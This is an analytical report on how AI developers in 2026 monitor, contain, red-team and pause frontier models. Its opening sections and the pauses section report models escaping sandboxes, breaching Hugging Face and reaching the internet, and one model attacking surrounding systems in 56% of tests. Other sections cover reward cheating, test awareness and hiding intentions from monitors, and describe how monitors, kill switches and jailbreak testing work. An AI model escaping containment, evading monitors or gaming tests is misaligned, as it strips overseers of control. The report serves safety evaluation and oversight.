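### Monitoring and the power to stop a model

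OpenAI monitors models for misbehavior in stages, much as developers screen customers' conversations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent, further automated investigation, and finally human review. The probes run on every token. The later stages examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.

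Before July, OpenAI mostly monitored what it considered its riskiest work. In August it began requiring the new monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is well designed because researchers eager to finish a run can't keep it going by arguing that a violation hasn't been proved.

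OpenAI tested the system by replaying its records of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the agents about an hour after the escape. The agents would have had to work roughly 30 times as fast to breach Hugging Face before the pause.

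That margin is large, but it comes from an incident that OpenAI already understood when it tested the system. The incident on September 20 was a better test because nobody knew about it in advance. The isolation failed, but monitoring, the second layer, flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. This was one case, and the timings come from OpenAI.

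An alert is useful only if someone can stop the model. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, Control Room marks its number as terminated, and the software rejects further requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all research jobs lose access to model output.

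OpenAI put the off switch in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs and could easily leave out a safety check. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Even an immediate stop can't undo what an agent has already done or shut down a program it has left running on someone else's computer.

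In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires computing equal to about 20% of the inference computing it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. Inference is the computing that produces the model's output, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run. If a run used 70% of its computing on the model's attempts at tasks and 30% on updating its weights, monitoring would add 14% to the total. That is a substantial amount of computing at this scale, but it may be less of a burden than the engineering work and the "great cost and delays" to research that OpenAI attributes to the new security requirements.

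### Anthropic's changes of August 31

The security changes described earlier, which Anthropic announced on August 31, 2026, help contain its own models as well as keep thieves out, because a model trying to send out data needs many of the same connections as a hacker trying to steal weights. Blocking outgoing traffic by default is especially useful because staff only have to approve the connections a job needs, rather than foresee every harmful destination.

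But the changes to Anthropic's own clusters can't fully prevent a repeat of the incidents it disclosed in July, which involved an error in an outside tester's setup. A developer that sends a dangerous model to another company for testing also has to make sure the model is isolated there. On August 7, OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. It could go further by requiring those controls and withholding the model until it has checked the partner's setup.

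### Four layers from research to release

On November 18, OpenAI described four layers of protection. Alignment training should make the model unwilling to do harm, sandboxing limits what it can reach, blocking safeguards stop particular actions, and monitoring detects bad behavior so that someone can respond. OpenAI uses all four throughout but relies on them differently as the model gains access to more systems.

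| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Stored web material and tools inside a sandbox | Isolation, with monitoring in case it fails |
| Internal use | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, blocking and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' data and tools | Safeguards against both misuse and misaligned actions |

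During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's alignment, which training is supposed to produce, but it can isolate the model because the model doesn't yet need to do useful work. Once staff use the model internally, they want it to read messages, change code and operate internal systems, and a sandbox that prevented all this would make it useless to them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the announcement, says the other safeguards at this stage focus on attempts to get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations.

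After release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who want to cause harm. For Astra, it added monitoring that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be acting without authorization. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the developer API the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

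The move from research to internal use seems to me the most delicate step, because OpenAI loosens the isolation based partly on its alignment tests. One set of these tests recreated the conditions of the July incident and gave models a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a developer can train a model to avoid a known kind of misbehavior without preventing others.

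A model may also recognize that it is in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the worry that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain informative. But OpenAI found that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so it has to keep rebuilding the tests.

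### Whether the barriers will hold for stronger models

A sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor, which may find a flaw that earlier models missed. OpenAI's practice of attacking its own barriers with AI agents helps because staff can fix the flaws the agents find. If the agents find none, that is less reassuring when they are weaker than the model that will run inside. OpenAI would need to repeat the attacks as its models improve, ideally using the new model itself, but it would have to contain that model during the attacks.

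Monitoring also becomes harder as models grow more capable, OpenAI says it has found, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has proposed capability limits that companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and it wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing will also struggle to judge whether the isolation and alignment are working.

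Outsiders have so far had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its own measures. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which should be more informative than replaying a past incident. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

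The assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which would show readers where evidence is missing.

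OpenAI announced nearly all of these requirements in blog posts. Until it publishes the rewritten Preparedness Framework that is meant to include them, it can loosen them without amending its scaling policy. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but hasn't said how good those safeguards must be.

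## Testing whether the safeguards are strong enough

A developer that has built a filter or a sandbox still must find out whether it works well enough to rely on. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2025, divides this work into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, collects evidence about them, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough.

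As with a numerical risk limit, the requirement is set before testing so that the results can't influence it. According to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, UK AISI was already testing companies' safeguards itself, but under those principles the developer still writes the requirement.

### Google's and Anthropic's procedures

When a Google model reaches a critical threshold for misuse, staff build safeguards, attack them, estimate the remaining risk, and repeat until they think the risk is acceptable. They then write a safety case, which Google's governance function must accept before the model can be released to outside users. If monitoring or an incident after release significantly changes the argument, the revised safety case goes back for another review.

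Google's estimate can take into account how well the safeguards resist attack, what would happen if someone got past them, how many people will have access, how much the model might improve after the assessment, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If such attempts appear to be rare, Google may accept weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for common crimes such as fraud, but much less so for a biological attack, because we would expect a few years without one even if the yearly risk were unacceptably high.

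*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that the framework cites for its list of safeguards, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous task, so safeguards against it aren't needed. Once the model can do the task, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards will prevent misuse. A control case goes out of date faster, because a new jailbreak can undermine it even if the model hasn't changed.

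Anthropic's May 2025 policy required its ASL-3 deployment safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic had to map the ways someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defense, and show through red-teaming (having people or models try to defeat a safeguard) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It also had to show that it could notice and fix new jailbreaks quickly. Because the test concerns consistent help, safeguards would fail it if attackers had a universal jailbreak, but not if a trick produced a single dangerous answer.

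Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). By March 2026, it was looking for universal jailbreaks in systems that customers were already using (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

Google's procedure requires a document and a decision, while Anthropic's set out what the tests had to show. Neither specifies how many hours of failed attacks would be enough to show that the safeguards are strong enough.

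### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could answer that question. Several of them work at AISI, and their argument follows AISI's five steps. They imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm from releasing the model stays below a fixed limit.

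The developer first defines the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work toward the harm. Experts then write a set of requests that represents the help such a person would need from the model.

Next, a red team tries to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's), and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered after a given number of hours. This gives one curve per tester, showing how long it takes to get around the safeguards.

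Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. When testers do something that would have led to a ban, they keep their accounts, but the developer adds hours to their total. A second team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The hours testers need to break the safeguards indicate how long attackers would need only if the testers are at least as skilled. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of breaking safeguards and pay them for success. The testers would own no shares in the company, could use anything a novice could use, and could buy jailbreaks on black markets. If such people need 200 hours, a novice should need at least as long.

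The developer also has to decide whether testers may know the right answers beforehand. A real novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and may lose weeks to a mistake. Testers who know the answers can see when the model is wrong and try again, so their results make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a novice. The example takes a middle course, as a recent Anthropic bounty did. Testers don't know the answers, but they can submit any number of guesses without penalty, at most one every five minutes.

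The last step turns hours into risk:

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long people keep trying. Safeguards reduce it by using up some of their time:

chance of success after (working time + evasion time) with safeguards = chance after the working time alone without them

Suppose getting around the safeguards makes every step take three times as long. Someone who gives up after 90 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 days with a model that had no safeguards. The figures below are invented.

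| Gives up after | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 270 days | 10 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Releasing the model without safeguards would add 0.74 successful attacks a year, and releasing it with them would add 0.08. Every would-be attacker could eventually get past the safeguards, but most would give up first, so the safeguards prevent about 89% of the added harm.

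This is the most useful idea in the paper, because developers can rarely claim that nobody will ever break a safeguard. It also shows that if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the evasion time falls to zero and all 0.74 extra attacks return.

The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, a one-month response would have been fast enough. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because people who had just gained full access still needed time to carry out an attack.

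### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose all of them conservatively. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

Much of the evidence in the final argument is "expert assessment" of how many people make attempts, how long they persist, how much harm a success causes, and whether the test requests are representative. In the table above, ten more people who persist for 270 days would raise the added risk from 0.08 to 0.13 attacks a year, and red-teaming would not reveal whether those people exist.

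The example also assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The developer retrains its filters against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, so during the test it retrains them after every three successful answers. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could ask every question they can think of in one night, save the answers and work from them for months, even after the developer has fixed the weakness. A novice won't know all the right questions on the first night, but could still collect far more answers than the test allows for.

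The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. It might well increase the number, since people who would never have started may try once the hard part is easy. If attempts tripled, the one-month grace period could be too long.

The example covers only novices who work alone. The developer has to show separately that the model doesn't add much risk by helping skilled teams, which becomes harder as models improve. The developer also has to show that the safeguards will stay in place, but the example simply claims that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. Stealing the weights would let an outsider remove them. In the earlier worked example, a 1% yearly chance of theft used up the entire risk budget, which suggests that a misuse safety case also needs a separate argument that the weights are secure.

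Finally, the formula can underestimate attackers' chance of success if the safeguards are very strong. It assumes that attackers keep using the model however long that takes, so if the safeguards slow them down enough, they appear less likely to succeed than they would be without the model. Real attackers would give up on the model and use the internet. A developer should therefore never let the calculated chance of success fall below the chance without the model.

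The method suits slow plans that need a lot of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or if the harm follows within days. Many cyberattacks would fall into this group.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent jailbreak attempts and the safeguard blocks them all. If the safeguard's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

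Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Clean independent attempts in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that an attacker with 300 attempts gets through at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

To show that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the developer would need nearly 90,000 test attempts without a single safeguard failure. The true failure rate may be much lower than the upper limit, but the developer can't show that from the test alone.

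These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, and red-team attempts usually aren't. If the 300 attempts consist of ten methods with 30 small variations each, and all variations of a method succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts. The upper limit on the share of such methods that work is then 26%. For the same reason, thousands of automated attempts can provide little evidence.

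Real attackers' attempts are not independent, and this helps the attackers. They learn from each refusal, concentrate on whatever came closest to working, and share what they find. If 1,000 people look for a universal jailbreak and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Once that person posts it, the other 999 have it too, and the average failure rate the developer measured no longer describes anyone's chances of success.

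Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge shows that safeguards can stop most attackers and still be defeated by one. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a case study by the bug bounty company HackerOne, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 messages to the model. Only four teams passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Two teams needed several different jailbreaks, one had a nearly universal method, and the fourth had a single method that worked on every level. If criminals had found that last method and published it, their one success would have mattered more than all the failed attempts.

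For these reasons, a developer learns more from how much skilled effort the first universal jailbreak took than from the percentage of attempts that failed. That effort is also the required input for the misuse safety case.

### When the tester is an AI

In 2026, Anthropic compared Anvil, a system that uses Claude to look for weaknesses in safeguards on its own, with the results of human testers in bug bounties from April to September. In one bounty on the biosecurity classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight test questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

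The biosecurity comparison covered 24 pairings of human and automated results, which Anthropic judged by the severity of the jailbreak each side had found. Anvil's jailbreak was more severe in 23 pairings and equally severe in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the system took no more than 48 hours and that the result let Anthropic bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027.

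Anvil also got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a third test, Anvil tried to make a model leak information about its private reasoning. It found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200, 智东西 reports.

Anthropic built Anvil, ran the bounties and judged the results, so an independent replication would be valuable. Anvil may also have had advantages that outsiders lack. For example, if it could send thousands of suspicious requests without losing its account, part of its lead came from avoiding a safeguard that customers would face.

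Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on human bounties. Anvil showed that the classifiers had more severe weaknesses all along, although someone who saw only that 430 hours had produced one serious jailbreak might have concluded that they were close to holding. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that testers are more capable than attackers, because a novice may soon be able to run a capable open-weight model against the safeguards overnight. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should therefore give its red team the best automated tools available and count computing time as well as human hours.

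The speed also helps defenders, who can rerun an automated test after each fix to check whether the fix stopped the whole method or only the version that the testers reported. A seven-week bounty can't keep up with filters that change every few days.

Outsiders have automated attack tools too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The testers used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that directs one model to attack another and scores the answers. Trying every request once with each family of attack would take more than 31,000 attempts per model, far more than most groups of people could manage by hand.

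Such a test covers many categories, while Anthropic's biosecurity bounty involved 430 hours of work on eight questions. A broad test can reveal a whole category that the developer forgot to protect. But an average over ten categories gives little idea of whether a determined person could get all the answers needed for one weapon. A scoring model may also count an answer as harmful when it contains only information available in a library.

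Amazon's test of Fable 5 was narrow, but it led to the model's suspension in June 2026. Anthropic responded that weaker models could do the same things. Many red-team reports leave out this comparison. They show that a safeguard failed, but the harm depends on how much more the attacker gained than other tools would have provided.

### Testing security

In a penetration test, testers attack a company's systems to find security weaknesses, much as red-teamers attack filters, within limits that they and the company agree on. Google uses the results to improve its infrastructure.

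A test team that breaks in proves that the defense is too weak, but a failed attempt shows only that the defense resists attackers with about as much time and freedom as the team had. A team of five with three weeks puts in 15 person-weeks. RAND's model of a routine state operation has 100 specialists working for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is nearly 350 times as much. The state's hackers can also bribe an employee or use passwords stolen in an earlier operation, methods that a test may rule out.

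Auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. An auditor might check 50 of last year's requests for access to the weights to confirm that a second employee approved each one. If all 50 were approved this way, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 6% of all requests broke the rule. With 10,000 requests a year, there could still be hundreds of violations, and a single one could be enough for a thief to get the weights. For a rule like this, it is better to have software check every request than to check a sample, and the auditor can spend the time looking for ways around the approval system.

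To simulate an insider, a company gives a tester an ordinary researcher's account and asks them to steal a harmless file that stands in for the model weights. This tests the controls that matter once someone has access, including whether anyone notices the theft. It would be particularly informative at Anthropic, whose ASL-3 standard no longer covers the employees with the best access.

Such exercises also help a developer judge how much it can infer from a year in which it detects no theft. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen its weights, and that it would have noticed such a theft 30% of the time. If it has noticed nothing, the chance of a theft falls only to about 15%. If it would have noticed 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Detecting no theft is therefore weak evidence that none occurred until the developer has measured how often it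 detects one.

A company can stage thefts to measure how often its security staff would catch a real one. If the staff get no warning and catch all 20 of 20 realistic attempts, the company can say with 95% confidence that they would miss less than about 14% of thefts of that kind. The result doesn't cover methods that nobody thought to stage, and a state may use one of those.

Developers can test containment more thoroughly, because the attacker is a model they can run as often as they like. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that, besides the flawed network connections mentioned earlier, the company's agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. The agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

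OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved on long tasks inside the company, this time with new safeguards in place, before redeploying the model. The new monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. Like the Hugging Face replay, this tested only failures that the company already knew about.

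### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this kind of argument to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

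The proposal would make pausing to gather evidence a normal part of training. OpenAI had already done this in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check the safeguards, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarizes what the documents should cover:

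- The developer should clean its training tasks and adjust its grading so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. The automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding it could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.
- It should track how often the model recognizes that it is in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further work.
- It should attack its sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run itself, after checking that this is safe, and also attack every service that the model could reach.
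- It should have live monitoring that catches nearly all harmful actions, with alerts that can pause a run automatically, and keep records that nobody can alter afterward.

The third item addresses a problem that ordinary safety cases don't have. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). An aircraft design stays the same while engineers test it, but a training run changes the model every hour, so last week's test was run on an earlier version. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards will also hold for the model it expects to have by the next check, and the faster the model improves, the more often it must check.

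The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices, and OpenAI lets each developer decide how much evidence is enough. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It had also begun to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

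### Who judges the evidence

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, which gives a body outside management some say, but OpenAI leaves the decision with management. At Google, both the people who write the safety case and those who approve it work for the company.

Internal reviewers can read a filter's code, look at customers' conversations, ask the engineers what worries them, and respond within hours when a new jailbreak appears. But they work for a company that wants to release the model, and that pressure can bias their testing even when everyone is sincere. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 40% chance of surviving any one red-team exercise. If staff run five exercises and make small, ineffective fixes after each failure, there is a 92% chance that the safeguard will survive at least one, and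 they may all believe that the last fix solved the problem.

An independent assessor can prevent this by fixing the number of tests and the pass mark beforehand and reporting every result. The assessor also needs enough access. An outsider who gets two weeks with a nearly finished model and can't see how the filters work may miss weaknesses that the developer's own staff would find in a day. The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November are an attempt to give independent assessors an insider's access.

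Government testers can bring knowledge that companies lack. Officials with access to intelligence, for example, can better judge which attackers a test should imitate. UK AISI argues that government evaluations have particular benefits for national security. Governments can also repeat tests to track how safeguards change over time.

But the trade association techUK (2024) reported that the British institute didn't intend its evaluations to certify a system as "safe" or "unsafe," and that it would keep its detailed methods secret so that nobody could prepare for them. It planned to publish only selected results. Withholding this information protects the tests, but the public then has to trust the institute much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer.

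The three policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all express an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, but that commits the companies to very little. Unless a law requires an audit, the developer decides who may test its safeguards, what they see, and whether a bad result delays the release.

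## When the safeguards fall short: pauses, exceptions and legal duties

When a test shows that a safeguard is too weak, the developer can repair it, restrict the model or stop work until the safeguard is ready. The first scaling policies relied on the threat of stopping. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. This gave a company that wanted to keep training a commercial reason to pay for safeguards early.

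### Anthropic's promise to stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same assurance. If no such measures were good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was weight security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of similar or greater capability until its security was adequate.

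That version already had an exception for competition. If another developer reached a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work to persuade the US government to regulate.

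Anthropic also relaxed some requirements after missing them. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Some tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, so Anthropic acknowledged in the new text that it couldn't yet predict such margins with confidence. It considered the risk minimal in both cases. But a company is under less pressure to follow a rule if it can rewrite the rule after breaking it, although rushed tests can be worse than late ones.

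Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, changed much more. Some of the most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its rivals, it no longer promises to pause. In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, but this adds no commitment.

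Anthropic will rarely be able to say that it has a significant lead, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. It also can't see what its rivals have in training. The condition gives a company that wants to be able to pause later a reason to get ahead now. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that a leading company can pull the others harder toward better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

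Version 3.2 lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside management who help oversee the company, ask for an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. The trustees can use a review to expose a weak argument for continuing, but this power doesn't let them order a pause.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar exception. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. It set four conditions:

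- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Confirming that a rival's safeguards are weaker could be difficult, because outsiders can test how often its model refuses but can't see how well it monitors accounts or how quickly it bans people.

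Google has no separate clause of this kind. It considers marginal risk when judging residual risk, so a rival's release can lower Google's requirements without any public announcement.

### The argument from marginal risk

The case for such exceptions is that a safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker has no good alternative. If a competitor sells an equally capable model without filters, someone whose request OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. OpenAI's filters would still inconvenience biologists and security staff but would prevent little harm. By one estimate, open-weight models take about four months to catch up in general capability, and as they do, the argument applies to more of what a developer protects.

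The argument's strength depends on how many attackers would switch. In the earlier worked example, an unguarded model added 9,000 expected deaths a year, and a filter that stopped 99% of misuse reduced this to 90. Suppose a rival now offers the same capability without a filter, and the first developer considers removing its own.

| Share of blocked attackers who would switch to the rival | Extra deaths a year if the developer removes its filter |
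|---|---|
| 0% | 8,910 |
| 50% | 4,455 |
| 90% | 891 |
| 99% | 89 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even if 90% of attackers would switch to a rival's model, removing the filter would add almost ten times as many deaths as the developer was willing to accept in total. Some people will never find the other model, won't have the hardware to run it, or will give up after the first refusal. A developer therefore needs good evidence that nearly all attackers would switch, not just that a careless rival already offers the capability, before it can justify a somewhat weaker filter.

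A second argument is that a careful company that stopped would earn less, attract fewer researchers and have less influence on how others build AI. Amodei calls his alternative a "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and competitors copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. A company that had stopped competing could not apply this pressure, because it would have no jobs to offer.

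The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a poor trade if even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence others this way from second place.

### How each developer can cite the others

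The main objection to the exceptions is that, if every developer has one, each can cite another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own, until no requirement binds anyone. In theory, OpenAI's fourth condition should prevent this. Two developers can't each be more protective than the other, so they can't both use the same clause to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

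In practice the condition depends on how accurately companies compare themselves with their rivals. Two developers might each have a filter that stops 95% of misuse, but overestimate their own by three percentage points. The first believes its filter stops 98%, so it loosens the filter to 93%, which it takes to be 96% and still better than its rival's 95%. The second now sees a competitor at 93% and can loosen its own filter to 91%, believing it to be 94%. Both can keep loosening their filters in good faith for as long as the error lasts. Such an overestimate is plausible because a company knows everything its own staff have done to protect a model but only part of what its rivals have done.

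Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of five developers decides that 50 more expected deaths a year isn't a "meaningful" increase, together they add 250. A policy that measures each increase against the current level of risk won't account for the total, because each accepted increase raises the baseline for the next.

The public acknowledgement OpenAI requires of itself is useful because outsiders can question the comparison before others rely on it. It would be more useful if OpenAI also had to publish the test behind its claim. Anthropic's old exception had the same weakness, but it did require the company to lobby for rules that would end the situation.

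The developers accept much of this criticism and answer that only shared rules can solve the problem. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it argued that if the careful companies stop, the least careful will determine how fast the technology advances. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. These arguments explain why a company might not want to pause alone, but they don't justify vague requirements, since OpenAI could publish how strong its own filters must be without waiting for anyone else.

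Amodei also makes a promise that doesn't mention rivals. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." That sounds stronger than anything in version 3, but thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei holds this belief or how he would find out if it were wrong. A capability threshold, for all its faults, specifies in advance what kind of evidence should change a company's mind.

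### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Despite the weaker promises, developers paused more in 2026 than they had when their policies were stricter on paper.

OpenAI stopped some internal work in early August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that by August 18 the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and was still holding its largest planned run. OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a general tightening, not only a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

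The second pause followed the September 20 escape, in which a model in training got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and used the time to attack its own defenses with teams of AI agents. Some of these agents reached the live internet, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

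Some of what OpenAI found during the pause helped other companies too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on a server. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI alerted them.

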